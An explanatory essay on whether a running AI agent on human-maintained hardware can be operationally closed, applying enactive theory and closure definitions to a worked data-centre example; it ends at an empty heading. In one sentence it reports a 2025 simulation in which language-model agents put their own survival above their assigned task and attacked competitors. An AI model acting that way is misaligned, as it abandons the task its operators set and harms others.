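# Operational closure of software that runs on hardware maintained by others

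## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Operational closure is an idea from theoretical biology and cognitive science. It describes a network in which each process depends on at least one of the others to keep going, and at least one of the others depends on it. The living cell is the standard example. It is much less clear whether a running AI program could be another, because people build the machines it runs on, pay for the electricity and repair what breaks.

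Suppose an AI agent runs for six weeks in a data centre, looking after a company's software. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, read the results and carry on for many steps without a person prompting each one. It writes notes to a file, reads them back the next day, and restarts its own subtasks when they crash. This is plausible, since *OpenLife* (2026), a study of language-model agents as a form of artificial life, lists file systems, online services, code execution and, increasingly, payment systems among the things such agents can now reach. During the same six weeks, a technician replaces two failed processors and a power supply, and a contractor repairs a pump in the cooling system. Does anything in this arrangement keep itself going, and if so, is it the program, the program together with its machines, or the company with its staff?

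Engineers use similar terms, which can mislead here. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls for "self-healing" and recovery in long-running agents so that the agents finish their tasks. The biological question is whether the process itself persists, even if it does nothing useful.

A model's weights are the numbers that training settled on, often many billions of them, stored in a file. The file does nothing until a serving program copies the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips that perform the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers at once. The program then runs a loop in which it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. With an agent, another program watches the output for tool requests, carries them out and adds the results to the text. All this draws electricity continuously, and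 nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which fans or circulating liquid must carry away before the chips slow down or shut off. An AI process is the running program, as distinct from the weights file and the machine. Its substrate is the physical equipment it runs on, meaning the chips, memory, power and cooling. One weights file can supply a thousand processes at once, or none, so any question about what keeps itself going has to be about the process.

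### From self-production to closure

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what all living things have in common. *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer's introduction to their work, sorts the usual scientific answers into two kinds: lists of the materials in living things, and lists of traits such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) instead looked at how processes relate to one another. They called the relation they found autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct thing in physical space. A cell does this with its enzymes and its membrane.

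Maturana and Varela use a car as their contrast case. Many processes go on inside a moving car, but none of them makes pistons or door panels. Factories make those, and they would work the same way if this car had never been driven. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, because their operation produces something other than themselves. An accelerator is like the car in this respect, since it produces text and was itself made in a fabrication plant. So if the question were strict self-production, the agent in the data centre would quickly fail. Being made of silicon would not be the reason, because Maturana and Varela held that a machine's organisation does not depend on what its parts are made of, as long as the parts can enter into the right relations.

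*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) already included a computer simulation of a minimal case, and *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) explains how it works. Particles, including a few catalysts, move at random over a two-dimensional grid. Catalysts turn raw particles into links, the links join into chains, and the chains decay. Raw particles pass through a chain easily, loose links hardly ever and catalysts never. A chain sometimes closes on itself to form a ring. When a segment of the ring decays, loose links trapped inside can fill the gap, so the boundary helps to keep in the material for its own repair.

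It is a nice result, but it is easy to read too much into it. Rubin, Roli and colleagues point out in *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) that the essential catalysts came from outside the system, so even the model did not make all of its own parts. The ring also depends on a computer that cannot repair itself, and it would disappear if the computer's power supply failed. More generally, a program can depict a self-maintaining thing without being one. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson write in *The Enactive Approach* that a model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a fluid-dynamics model of a river is a river.

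In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) widened the idea by keeping the circular form of autopoiesis but dropping the requirement that the processes produce material components. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, he found a similar organisation in nervous systems and immune networks, and hinted that it might occur in conversations. According to Rubin and colleagues, Varela published the thesis that every autonomous system is "organizationally closed" in 1978 and stated it in full in 1979, and the term "operational closure" arrived with his 1987 book with Maturana. Thompson gives a short version of the idea in a blog post also titled *The Enactive Approach*, quoting *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which he wrote with Varela and Eleanor Rosch. In an operationally closed system, "the results of its processes are those processes themselves."

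This step makes the AI question worth asking, because a program that builds no chips might still belong to a set of processes that sustain one another. Finding out whether it does requires a criterion, independent of intuitions about life, for when one process sustains another.

### Enabling relations and the closed network

Di Paolo and Thompson illustrate the difference between contextual and enabling relations with a scientist intervening in a laboratory. When she raises the thermostat setting, the room stays at a higher temperature. When she unplugs the air conditioning, temperature regulation stops. A relation is contextual if changing A alters B without stopping it, as with the thermostat setting, and enabling if removing A stops B, as with the air conditioning.

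The same two interventions are possible in the data centre. Editing the agent's instructions changes what it writes, and cutting the power to the rack stops it from writing at all. In the air-conditioning example, pulling the plug ends the regulation of the room's temperature but not the temperature itself, so an enabling relation makes sense only once the observer has said which process she is watching. Similarly, a technician who removes a server with a failing chip stops the computation on that server, but the six-week job continues if the operator's software reloads the agent's files on another machine. Anyone who says that the chip enables "the agent" therefore has to say whether they mean the computation on that server or the six-week job. Di Paolo and Thompson add that enabling relations hold only in given circumstances, and the spare machine is one of those circumstances.

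Now let the scientist draw a circle for every process she studies, and an arrow from A to B whenever A enables B. Contextual relations get no arrow. Operational closure is a property of the resulting diagram. Write A → B for "A enables B". A set C of processes is operationally closed when, for every process x in C,

- some other process y in C has y → x, and
- some other process z in C has x → z.

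The smallest case has two members, with y and z the same process. Di Paolo and Thompson find it in the cell. Without the membrane, the cell's catalysts would drift apart, and the reactions that depend on them would run at a very different rate or not at all, so membrane → metabolism. The membrane also wears out, and metabolism produces the materials to repair it, so metabolism → membrane, which closes the loop. Real cells contain many more such dependencies, but these two are enough to meet the definition.

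Di Paolo and Thompson concede that finding closure depends partly on the observer, who chooses which processes to study. Someone who never looked at the membrane would miss the loop, and a later study may show that the network is bigger than she first thought. But once she has found a loop, whether it is one no longer depends on her. Only a change in the processes themselves, such as one of them stopping, can undo it.

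The definition is slightly looser than it looks. Suppose one process connects two otherwise separate loops, so that the first loop enables it and it enables something in the second. The connecting process has an arrow in and an arrow out, so the whole collection satisfies the wording, although nothing in the second loop does anything for the first. This matters for large installations, where one-way dependencies are common. A safer test is whether a path of arrows leads from each process back to itself.

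### Closure without independence

An operationally closed network may rely on processes outside it, as Di Paolo and Thompson state explicitly. Plants need sunlight to photosynthesise, but nothing they do keeps the sun burning. The sun is therefore outside the network, and the plant's own processes still form loops. A by-product that the network enables, but that enables nothing in the network, is also outside it. Varela goes further and treats dependence as part of the idea. A living system has to set itself apart from its surroundings while staying coupled to them, since it would dissolve without them.

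Software's dependence on engineers is the most common objection to calling it self-sustaining, but it does not by itself rule out closure. Every organism depends on something it does not maintain, as plants depend on the sun. If such dependence ruled out closure, no plant would have it. This does not show that an AI process has closure, which still requires finding a loop. Technicians also differ from the sun because they replace damaged parts, while sunlight does not replace damaged leaves, and any classification of outside help must account for that difference.

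Some recent writing on AI uses "closure" to mean independence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines "maintenance closure" as keeping a set share of a baseline score for a set number of days without human patches. This is one of several competing senses of closure, and a system could meet it without containing any loop of enabling relations.

The theory requires more of a living thing than operational closure. Di Paolo and Thompson add precariousness, the condition that a process in the network would stop without the rest of the network, whatever outside support remained. They call the combination of closure and precariousness autonomy.

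### Why enactive theorists care

The question matters a good deal to enactive theorists, though a software engineer might see it as one of classification. The enactive approach, which *The Embodied Mind* launched, treats cognition as something an organism does in keeping itself alive and dealing with its surroundings, rather than as building an inner picture of the world. In a blog post, Thompson calls autonomy the approach's foundational concept.

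In this argument, meaning arises from self-maintenance. A system that must keep itself going can do better or worse at it, so some things in its surroundings help it and others harm it. Varela's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar has its chemical properties whether or not a bacterium is around, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it to keep going. Di Paolo and Thompson call the resulting behaviour sense-making, and hold that a system is cognitive when the norm of its own continued existence and flourishing governs what it does.

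Tying behaviour to metabolism has some laboratory support. In some species of bacteria, movement towards nutrients depends on the cell's metabolic state, though for decades researchers modelled it as if it did not. Chemicals that excite the same sensors as a nutrient do not attract these bacteria if the cells cannot metabolise them. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells moving towards that attractant but not towards others. These findings show that metabolism can steer behaviour in bacteria. They cannot show that cognition requires a metabolism, a stronger claim that rests on the philosophical argument.

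If one accepts that argument, an AI process without autonomy is not a cognitive system in the enactive sense, however well it writes. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws this conclusion for large language models because they learn by imitating patterns in human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without relying on an external signal. Behaviour that looks like self-preservation would not change the conclusion, because what matters to an enactivist is whether the process really depends on what it does. *OpenLife* cites a 2025 experiment in which Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated world short of resources. Some agents put their own survival above their assigned task and even attacked competitors, but winning simulated food does not power the hardware an agent runs on. Di Paolo and Thompson say only that computers do not "typically" work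 as a precarious closed network does, which leaves open the possibility that an unusual computer could.

Finding closure in an AI process would not show that it was alive or had a mind. Di Paolo and Thompson themselves point to trivial cases of closure. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by simple rules, the cells can settle into a state where each stays the same because its neighbours do. This mutual dependence makes the cells a closed network, but nobody considers them an organism.

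Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, raise a deeper objection, siding with Maturana against the later enactivists. They accept that living things are closed. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, in a circuit that passes through the environment. But a circuit has no beginning, end or direction, so nothing in it makes the environment the part that the rest is aimed at. Purpose and a point of view therefore cannot come from closure. The enactivist can reply that the bacterium's body makes it responsive to sugar in particular. Villalobos and Ward answer that a candle flame also persists only while certain gases reach it and is indifferent to argon, yet no one concludes that it values oxygen.

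Di Paolo and Thompson require precariousness as well as closure. For cognition, they also require adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate itself as its conditions get better or worse. A candle flame has little adaptivity. Whether adding it is enough to give a system a point of view remains in dispute. That dispute doesn't affect the definition of closure, so people on either side could agree on every dependency in a diagram of a data centre.

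## Choosing which kind of closure to test for

The word "closed" came into this field from algebra, where a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The whole numbers are closed under addition, because adding two of them always gives a whole number, but not under division, because 3 divided by 2 is not a whole number. Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, traces Varela's idea back to this definition and adds that biologists increasingly agree that closure is important, but not on what it is.

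Asking whether the whole numbers are closed makes little sense without naming an operation, and the same is true of a thermostat or a program. Theorists have called physical systems closed when their signals loop back, when their processes sustain one another, when their parts rebuild one another, or when an observer can predict them without looking outside. A running program meets some of these conditions and fails others. None of them requires a system to be sealed off, a condition Mossio calls material closure.

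### Circuits without entries or exits

In papers from 1970 and 1975, Maturana described an animal's sensing and moving as functionally closed, meaning they form a circuit with no entry and no exit. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, treat this as the root of the enactive idea and explain it with a thermostat. The thermostat has two working parts, a metal strip that bends as it warms and a radiator, connected by a wire.

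If a thermostat's strip is in one house and its radiator is in another, the circuit is open. When the strip's house gets cold, the strip switches on the radiator through the wire, but the radiator heats the other house, which has no effect on the strip. If both parts are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air bends the strip, and the strip switches the radiator off. The thermostat's parts are the same in both cases, but in the second the air links the radiator to the strip, just as the wire links the strip to the radiator. Villalobos and Dewhurst therefore count the air as part of the working circuit.

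In a closed circuit, people call the strip the input and the radiator the output for convenience, because they care about the temperature of the room. Someone interested in the wiring could just as well call the radiator the input, since it takes a signal from the strip. The circuit still has an outside, because the air in other houses plays no part in it.

Software can easily close circuits of this kind. The agent on the six-week job writes notes to a file and reads them the next day, so what it reads depends on what it wrote. Villalobos and Dewhurst make a similar case for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In a conversation with a chatbot, the circuit closes through the person typing. A program that transcribes recordings for a customer who never replies is more like the thermostat in two houses. The same model could do all these jobs, so functional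 closure depends on where the output goes as much as on the program.

This sense is too weak for a question about upkeep, because a circuit counts as closed if its parts merely influence one another. Moving the radiator to another house opens the loop, but the strip still bends and the radiator still heats. Villalobos and Dewhurst also treat the energy supply, temperature and humidity as enabling conditions in the wider surroundings, outside the circuit. The agent's circuit through its notes would therefore be equally closed whether the agent earned the money for its electricity or a stranger paid for it.

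### Processes that depend on processes

Operational closure requires enabling relations between processes rather than mere influence. Varela's 1979 definition, which Mossio quotes, also requires the processes to make the system a unity recognisable in the space where they take place. The diagram of arrows leaves out this second requirement.

Under this definition, whether the one-house thermostat is operationally closed depends on which of its processes the observer follows. If the observer follows the strip's bending, there is no loop, because the strip would go on bending with the weather without the radiator, so the radiator affects it only contextually. But the observer could instead follow the strip's regular swing across the set temperature and the radiator's regular switching on and off. In steady cold weather, removing the radiator ends the swing, because the room stays cold, and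 removing the strip ends the switching. Each process then enables the other, so the thermostat is operationally closed. It is also precarious, as Di Paolo and Thompson require, since each process stops when the other does.

*Constraints and Organisational Closure*, the opening chapter of Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015), uses the water cycle as an example. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns to the sea through rivers, with each stage supplying the next. A definition of closure that requires only that processes depend on one another therefore includes the water cycle as well as the cell.

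An enactivist could reply that evaporation's dependence on rain shows only over a very long time, because if rain stopped, the rivers would dry up long before the sea did. But the water cycle is still a loop, even if a slow one. Varela's clause about unity looks more promising, since the water cycle, unlike a cell, has no boundary. However, Moreno and Mossio agree with theorists who would replace the physical boundary with a functional one. They acknowledge that this looser requirement lets in still more irrelevant systems, so the definition of closure has to become stricter elsewhere.

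Nave's philosophy thesis *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) applies the objection to a computer system. National Grid's control centre near Reading monitors millions of sensors and balances supply against demand to hold Britain's power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on the electricity it helps keep flowing, so if its balancing failed, it would stop once its backup generators ran out. Nave compares this mutual dependence to the water cycle and concludes that closure among processes, even precarious ones, misses what is distinctive about organisms. The centre's transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout and could resume work when the power returned, whereas a cell deprived of energy loses the enzymes and the membrane that did its work.

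### Structures that rebuild one another

Nave prefers closure of constraints, which Montévil and Mossio set out in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). In their account, processes are all the changes that occur as matter and energy pass through a system. Constraints act on those changes but stay the same over the relevant time.

In a car engine, burning fuel releases energy in every direction, and the cylinder walls turn part of it into a push on the piston. A single stroke takes around a hundredth of a second, and the walls are the same at the end of it as at the beginning. Over ten years they wear, which is why the definition has to include a timescale. A structure C constrains the change from A to B over a time τ if two things hold:

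- C makes a difference to how A turns into B, and
- the features of C that make this difference stay unchanged during τ.

Other features of C may change. Moreno and Mossio's example is a river that erodes its banks. The water reshapes the banks over the river's whole history, but while one particular body of water travels from a point upstream to a point downstream, the banks stay put and steer it, so they are a constraint over that time.

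Suppose C₁ constrains some process over a short time. C₁ depends on another constraint, C₂, if C₂ constrains, often over a longer time, a process that makes or repairs features C₁ needs for its work, and C₁ would lack those features without that process. A set of constraints is closed when each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Operational closure has the same pattern, but here the circles in the diagram are structures, and an arrow means that one structure helps maintain another.

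In a cell, enzymes steer chemical reactions without being used up by them, and other enzymes steer the reactions that make those enzymes. Moreno and Mossio note that whether a change counts as replacement or repair depends on the scale of description. When a cell destroys and rebuilds individual enzymes, it replaces those enzymes and repairs the enzyme population, which persists. Likewise, swapping a failed server in a data centre replaces the server and repairs the cluster.

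The water cycle fails this test because no stage stays unchanged while shaping another. Clouds turn into rain and rain into rivers, so each stage disappears in making the next. The soil and the sun do shape the cycle, but they are external to it. Mossio and Bich (2014) conclude in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a circular arrangement determines its own conditions of existence only when it constrains itself, which in living things means a network of mutually dependent constraints. Critics object that some simple non-living systems may pass even this stricter test.

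Two earlier theorists differ on how much of itself a system has to rebuild. The biologist Robert Rosen held in 1991 that a material system is an organism only if it produces within itself everything that brings about its transformations. Stuart Kauffman described a less demanding cycle in 2000, in which constraints turn a release of energy into work, and the work rebuilds at least some of the constraints. A single purchased chip would disqualify an AI system under Rosen's definition, while rebuilding a single part for itself might be enough under Kauffman's. Rosen's standard is hard for organisms to meet too, because people have to eat vitamins that many of their enzymes need to work.

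A chip fits the definition of a constraint very well because it steers electric currents for years, while one step of computation takes a tiny fraction of a second. The weights in its memory are constraints too, since they shape what each input turns into without being altered. One constraint can also depend on another. The memory that accelerators use loses its charge in well under a second unless a refresh circuit keeps rewriting it, so the stored weights depend on that circuit. But the weights do nothing to rebuild the circuit, and when it fails, a technician installs a new part from a factory.

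Howard Pattee, whose account Mossio also reviews, described closure in terms of information. Genes have an effect only because certain molecules translate them, and the genes carry the information for making those molecules. Pattee called this semantic closure. A weights file likewise has an effect only because a chip reads it, but it contains no instructions for making the chip.

Two monitoring programs that each restore the other's damaged code would come closer to closure of constraints, since the code of each steers the process that repairs the other. The dependence is weak, though, because undamaged code stays in memory without the other program. Even if damage were frequent enough to make mutual repair necessary, the closed set would include only the two patterns in memory, not the chips that hold them.

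Nave's contrast between electronics that survive a power cut and a cell that falls apart needs qualifying, because some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism and then grow again. Durability alone therefore cannot separate organisms from machines. The origin of their structures still can, since the bacterium built its own spore, while the control centre did not build its transistors.

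### Prediction without the hardware

Information theory supplies a sense of closure that has nothing to do with building or repair. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a system is informationally closed when its surroundings add nothing to a forecast of its next state, for an observer who already knows its present state. With S for the system, E for the environment and t for the time, the condition is

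I(S at t+1 ; E at t | S at t) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". A counter that goes up by one every second is closed, because its present value determines the next. Suppose instead that it goes up only when a fair coin lands heads. The count alone then leaves two equally likely next values, which is one bit of uncertainty, and knowing how the coin landed removes it. The quantity is therefore one bit, and the counter is open.

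A zero can mean that the surroundings have no effect on the system, or that the system already contains whatever information about them would help with the forecast. For example, if a program stores the correct timetable of electricity prices and acts on it, looking up the prices won't improve the forecast of an observer who can read its memory.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, apply the idea to the levels of a single system. Instead of asking whether the neighbourhood of the system helps the forecast, they ask whether the fine physical detail underneath it does. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors are irrelevant. Let X be the microscopic state of the hardware and Z the state of the program, which X determines. Z is informationally closed with respect to X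 when

I(past of Z ; future of Z) = I(past of X ; future of Z).

Because X determines Z, the past of X determines the past of Z. The right-hand side therefore equals the left-hand side plus any information the past of X gives about the program's future beyond what the past of Z gives. The two sides are equal exactly when this extra information is zero, which is again the condition of Bertschinger and colleagues, with the hardware's fine detail in place of the environment.

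Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by grouping past states according to the forecast each gives for the program. They do this once with the program's past states and once with the hardware's. If the two sets of groups match one to one, every difference in the hardware that matters to the program already appears in the program's own state, and someone can control the program without examining the hardware. *Emergence* (2025), a review, gives the everyday version, which is that changing a program's code reliably changes the computer's state, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

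Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. They also define a level of a system as computationally closed when merging states in the simplest model of the microscopic behaviour gives the simplest model of that level. When the microscopic state at each moment determines the level's state, as it does for a program, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but not the other way round.

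Two limits on these results matter for the AI question. First, closure in prediction guarantees closure in control only when the description of the microscopic level is complete. Second, a component that is random at every moment counts as informationally closed, because fine detail cannot improve predictions of it. Rosas and colleagues address this by classing such a level as computationally trivial. They also note that theoretical biologists have often regarded causal closure as necessary, but not sufficient, for living systems to persist.

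A program can be informationally closed with respect to its hardware and still depend entirely on a maintenance crew. While some machine is running the program, details of that machine don't improve predictions of what the program does next, because many different machines would give the same result. This does not imply that the program could run without a machine.

Better outside upkeep brings a program closer to informational closure. If the program's possible states include "stopped", a cracked solder joint or a slowing fan helps to predict that it will stop tomorrow, and the program's own variables usually do not. The program is very nearly closed over one second, but not over six weeks without technicians. Good technicians keep hardware faults from affecting the program, so a program might score well on informational closure simply because others maintain its hardware well.

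A similar confusion underlies a dispute about the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things keep themselves in a limited range of states. The theory relies on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that stands between a system's inside and its outside, so that neither affects the other directly. Some of Friston's supporters equate the blanket with the way a living thing sets itself apart from its surroundings. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) rejects this because an operationally closed system sets itself apart through its own processes. A statistical boundary can exist without anything inside the system making or repairing it.

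### The sense that maintained hardware calls for

An AI process would eventually stop without technicians, so the relevant kind of closure must concern persistence. This rules out functional and informational closure. Operational closure concerns persistence and applies to software as readily as to chemistry. Its drawback is that thermostats and weather also count as operationally closed.

Closure of constraints is better suited to the technician's work, because replacing a failed chip renews a constraint, whereas delivering electricity feeds a process. A definition that treated the two alike would miss what is unusual about the help that software gets. But no program currently rebuilds the chips it runs on, so if this were the only test, every program would fail it and the results would show nothing about how a program's processes depend on one another. It seems better to look first for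 a loop of enabling relations, check that the loop is precarious, and then find out which constraints the loop renews and which ones other people renew for it. That last step identifies who maintains existing structures, so it differs from measuring manufacturing closure, which is the share of its own parts that a productive system can make.

A candle flame shows why both definitions are necessary. Villalobos and Ward, who used the flame to argue against the enactivists, were not sure whether it has the circular organisation that enactivists require. It appears to have it under the enabling definition, because heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour gives off heat, and either process stops without the other. But the flame uses up the wick and the solid wax, which steer the burning, and never renews them.

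The table compares the flame with the one-house thermostat, a swimming bacterium and the six-week agent, which runs on machines that other people repair.

| System | Functional closure | Operational closure | Closure of constraints | Informational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes. The radiator acts on the strip through the air. | Depends on the description. The strip and the radiator each last without the other, but their on-off rhythms do not. | No. The strip and the wire steer the heating, and the heating does not repair them. | No. Knowing the temperature outdoors improves a forecast of when the radiator will come on. |
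| Candle flame | Yes. The flame changes the air around it, and the air changes the flame. | Yes. Burning melts and vaporises the wax, and the vapour keeps the burning going. | No. The wick and the wax steer the burning, and the flame consumes them. | No. Knowing about a draught helps to predict the next flicker. |
| Bacterium | Yes. What it senses depends on where it swims, and where it swims depends on what it senses. | Yes. The membrane holds the metabolism together, and the metabolism repairs the membrane. | Yes. Enzymes steer the reactions that make the membrane and other enzymes, and the membrane keeps the enzymes in place. | No. Knowing how much sugar is nearby helps to predict what it does next. |
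| Running program | Yes. It reads notes that it wrote earlier. | Undecided without a map of its dependencies. Writing and reading notes may enable each other, but the power supply normally does not depend on what the program computes. | No. Chips steer the computation, and technicians and factories renew the chips. | Nearly, towards the hardware, for as long as the hardware works. No, towards its users, whose next message it cannot fully predict. |

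## Mapping what keeps an AI process running

Nobody can tell from a program's code alone whether the program is operationally closed, because closure depends on what would stop without what. Di Paolo and Thompson present their account of autonomy as a step-by-step procedure for answering such questions empirically. The part that concerns closure transfers easily to a data centre:

1. List the processes to study. For each one, state what counts as its still going on, over what period and in what circumstances.
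2. Take one process away and leave the rest alone.
3. Draw an arrow from it to every process that stops. Draw nothing to a process that merely changes.
4. Restore it and do the same with the next process on the list.
5. Search the finished diagram for a closed set.

Every entry on the list has to be a process. The entry for a notes file is therefore the work of keeping it up to date, which can lapse. Five identical copies of a service make one entry. Losing a single copy stops nothing, so an observer who removed and restored each copy in turn would wrongly conclude that nothing depended on the service.

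An engineer can carry out some removals, such as unplugging a test machine, but will have to imagine others, such as switching off the cooling in a working data centre. People are not very good at predicting how complicated systems fail. *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists not testing components during dependency failures as a common mistake. A component cannot do its core job without a hard dependency, while losing a soft dependency leaves it working less well.

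That is close to the difference between enabling and contextual relations, but AWS is concerned with whether the job gets done, while the closure test is about whether the process keeps running. For example, a server that returns only error messages has failed its customers but is still running.

### Pruning the diagram

An observer can find loops in a small diagram by eye, but the list for a real installation may have hundreds of processes. A simple algorithm can find any loops there. It deletes every process that has no incoming arrow from another process still on the list, or no outgoing arrow to one. Each deletion can remove a neighbour's last incoming or outgoing arrow, so the algorithm repeats the pass until it deletes nothing.

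In a chain of four processes, A → B → C → D, the first pass deletes A because nothing enables it and D because it enables nothing. B then has no incoming arrow and C has no outgoing one, so the second pass deletes both. If D also enabled B, the passes would delete only A and leave the loop B → C → D → B.

The algorithm never deletes a member of a closed set. Each member has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member, and it keeps both until one of those members is deleted. So no member can be deleted first.

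A diagram without a cycle ends up empty, however many arrows it has. Every survivor has an arrow to another survivor, so a path along these arrows can always continue. Because the list is finite, the path must eventually return to a process it has already passed through, and the stretch in between is a cycle.

The processes left after pruning may belong to separate loops. Two cells in different dishes, for example, would both survive pruning, but they are not one organism. The last step is to group the remaining processes, putting two in the same system only if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. A process with no such two-way connection to any other belongs to no loop and drops out.

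### The six-week agent

The agent that looks after a company's software for six weeks is a good test case. Suppose it runs on one machine with no spare, and the map of what keeps it running has seven entries. The agent loop is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool requests. The model server runs on a different machine and computes text for this agent and many other customers. Note-keeping maintains the file where the agent records its work, and a supervisor is a small program that restarts the loop when it crashes. The remaining entries are power, cooling and the technicians' repairs.

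During the six weeks, the loop crashes at least once, a pump fails in the cooling system, the model server's machine loses two processors, and the agent's machine loses its power supply.

| Process removed | What stops within six weeks |
|---|---|
| Power | Cooling, model server, supervisor, agent loop, note-keeping |
| Cooling | Model server, supervisor, agent loop, note-keeping |
| Technicians' repairs | Cooling, model server, supervisor, agent loop, note-keeping |
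| Model server | Agent loop, note-keeping |
| Supervisor | Agent loop and note-keeping, from the first crash onwards |
| Agent loop | Note-keeping |
| Note-keeping | The agent loop, or nothing, depending on the design |

Suppose first that losing the notes would not stop any other process. The first pass deletes power and the technicians' repairs, because no other entry enables them, and note-keeping, because it enables no other entry. The second pass deletes cooling, which has lost its incoming arrows, and the agent loop, whose only outgoing arrow went to note-keeping. The third pass deletes the model server and the supervisor, which leaves the diagram empty.

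If losing the notes stops the loop, the first pass removes power and repairs, the second removes cooling, and the third removes the model server and supervisor. The agent loop and note-keeping remain because each enables the other. So in this example, whether the agent belongs to a closed network depends on whether the loop needs the notes.

A few lines of code can determine whether an agent's notes file helps keep it running. In one design, the program loads the developer's instructions every time it starts, and the notes only supplement them. If someone deletes the file, the agent starts its task again and perhaps repeats a week's work. Its behaviour changes, possibly a lot, but it keeps running. In another design, the file contains the task and a list of what to do next, and the program exits when it finds no open task, so deleting the file stops the agent. The model, the chips and the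 quality of the agent's writing could be the same in both designs.

The answer also depends on which process the observer follows. Under the first design, the loop survives the loss of the notes, but the six-week job may not if nothing else records its progress. Someone mapping the job instead of the loop would then draw the arrow. Both maps are legitimate as long as the observer chooses which process to map before the removal and keeps to that choice for every other arrow.

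Good engineering tends to remove this arrow, the agent's dependence on its notes. AWS suggests building default parameters into a program so that it still works when its usual data store is unavailable. Instructions that load at every start similarly let an agent work without its notes. An agent that cannot run without its notes is closer to operational closure, but most engineers would call it badly designed.

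The same building may contain a loop that doesn't include the agent. Data centres pass their electricity through battery units that smooth it and cover short outages. If these units shut down when they overheat, they need the cooling pumps, and the pumps need electricity from the units, so the two enable each other. Suppose the observer lists the battery units in place of power, and the agent is of the kind that stops without its notes. Pruning then deletes only the technicians' repairs and leaves six of the seven entries. The observer might wrongly conclude that the agent, the model server, the electricity and the cooling all sustain one another.

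Grouping processes that have paths to each other in both directions corrects this. The battery units and the cooling form one loop, and the agent loop and note-keeping form another. No arrow leads from the agent back to the electricity. The model server and the supervisor lie between the two loops and belong to neither.

Montévil and Mossio have a different safeguard, which they wrote for constraints. They call a closed set strictly closed if it cannot be split into two closed sets. Applied to these six processes, this rule wrongly counts them as a single system. The six cannot be split because the model server fits in neither half, since it enables nothing in the electrical loop and nothing in the agent's loop enables it. The rule can also be too strict. Two loops that depend on each other in both directions may still split into two closed halves, although neither would last without the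 other. This case is plausible because, as Montévil and Mossio point out, biological systems contain many overlapping closed subsystems.

### Language models and agents that rewrite their notes

In *Transforming Agency*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025, the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models are agents in the enactive sense. They require an agent to sustain itself as a distinct individual, to have norms that arise from doing so, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. The first requirement bears most directly on closure, and they conclude that a language model fails it because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it.

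One of their reasons is that a language model depends on people and tools for its existence and maintenance, but such dependence does not rule out closure. Their other observations are stronger because they concern whether the computation helps sustain the weights and chip that enable it, and it does not. Once training is over, processing a text leaves no trace in the model, apart from the output that goes back in as input. The hardware, they add, is unaffected by what kind of processing takes place, or whether any does. That is a slight exaggeration, since heavy computation heats a chip, but the heat does not keep the chip in existence.

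An agent that rewrites its notes is affected by its own activity, since what it wrote yesterday changes what it does today. Whether the agent is also a product of that activity depends on whether it would stop running without it, and the arrow in the map that represents this dependence is disputed.

Barandiaran and Almendros, who consider such agents, compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to pursue his aims. They accept that extended memory, planning and tools let a language model partly escape its reactive nature, but maintain that it still has no individuality or norms of its own. Most of their argument concerns the model, though, and they say little about why an extended agent must lack individuality. Their conclusion seems right for an agent that can start again without its notes.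 If losing the notes would stop the agent, its loop and its notes sustain each other in a small way, and showing that this falls short of individuality requires a further argument. Precariousness, the next test, might provide one.

Their theory also allows for self-maintenance without a metabolism. They argue that a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network, and an AI agent might have a rough equivalent. Suppose the program around the agent deletes each day's notes at midnight, and the notes include an instruction to write a fresh set for tomorrow that repeats the instruction. The instruction lasts only because the agent follows it, and the agent keeps following it only because it is in the notes. But if the developer's fixed instructions also require the agent to keep notes, as they often do, the practice would survive without the instruction in the notes, and there would be no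 closed loop.

*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a review of the links between language models and artificial life, describes agents that change more than their notes: they judge their own outputs and train further on the best of them. Such an agent's activity shapes its weights, but the weights file would persist unchanged if the training stopped, so the relation is contextual. Nisioti and colleagues use a permissive sense of autonomy, in which most language-model agents qualify because they have some control over how they act. They treat self-sustainability, the management of a system's own matter and energy, separately and note that people often consider it out of reach for digital agents.

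### A cluster manager that runs itself

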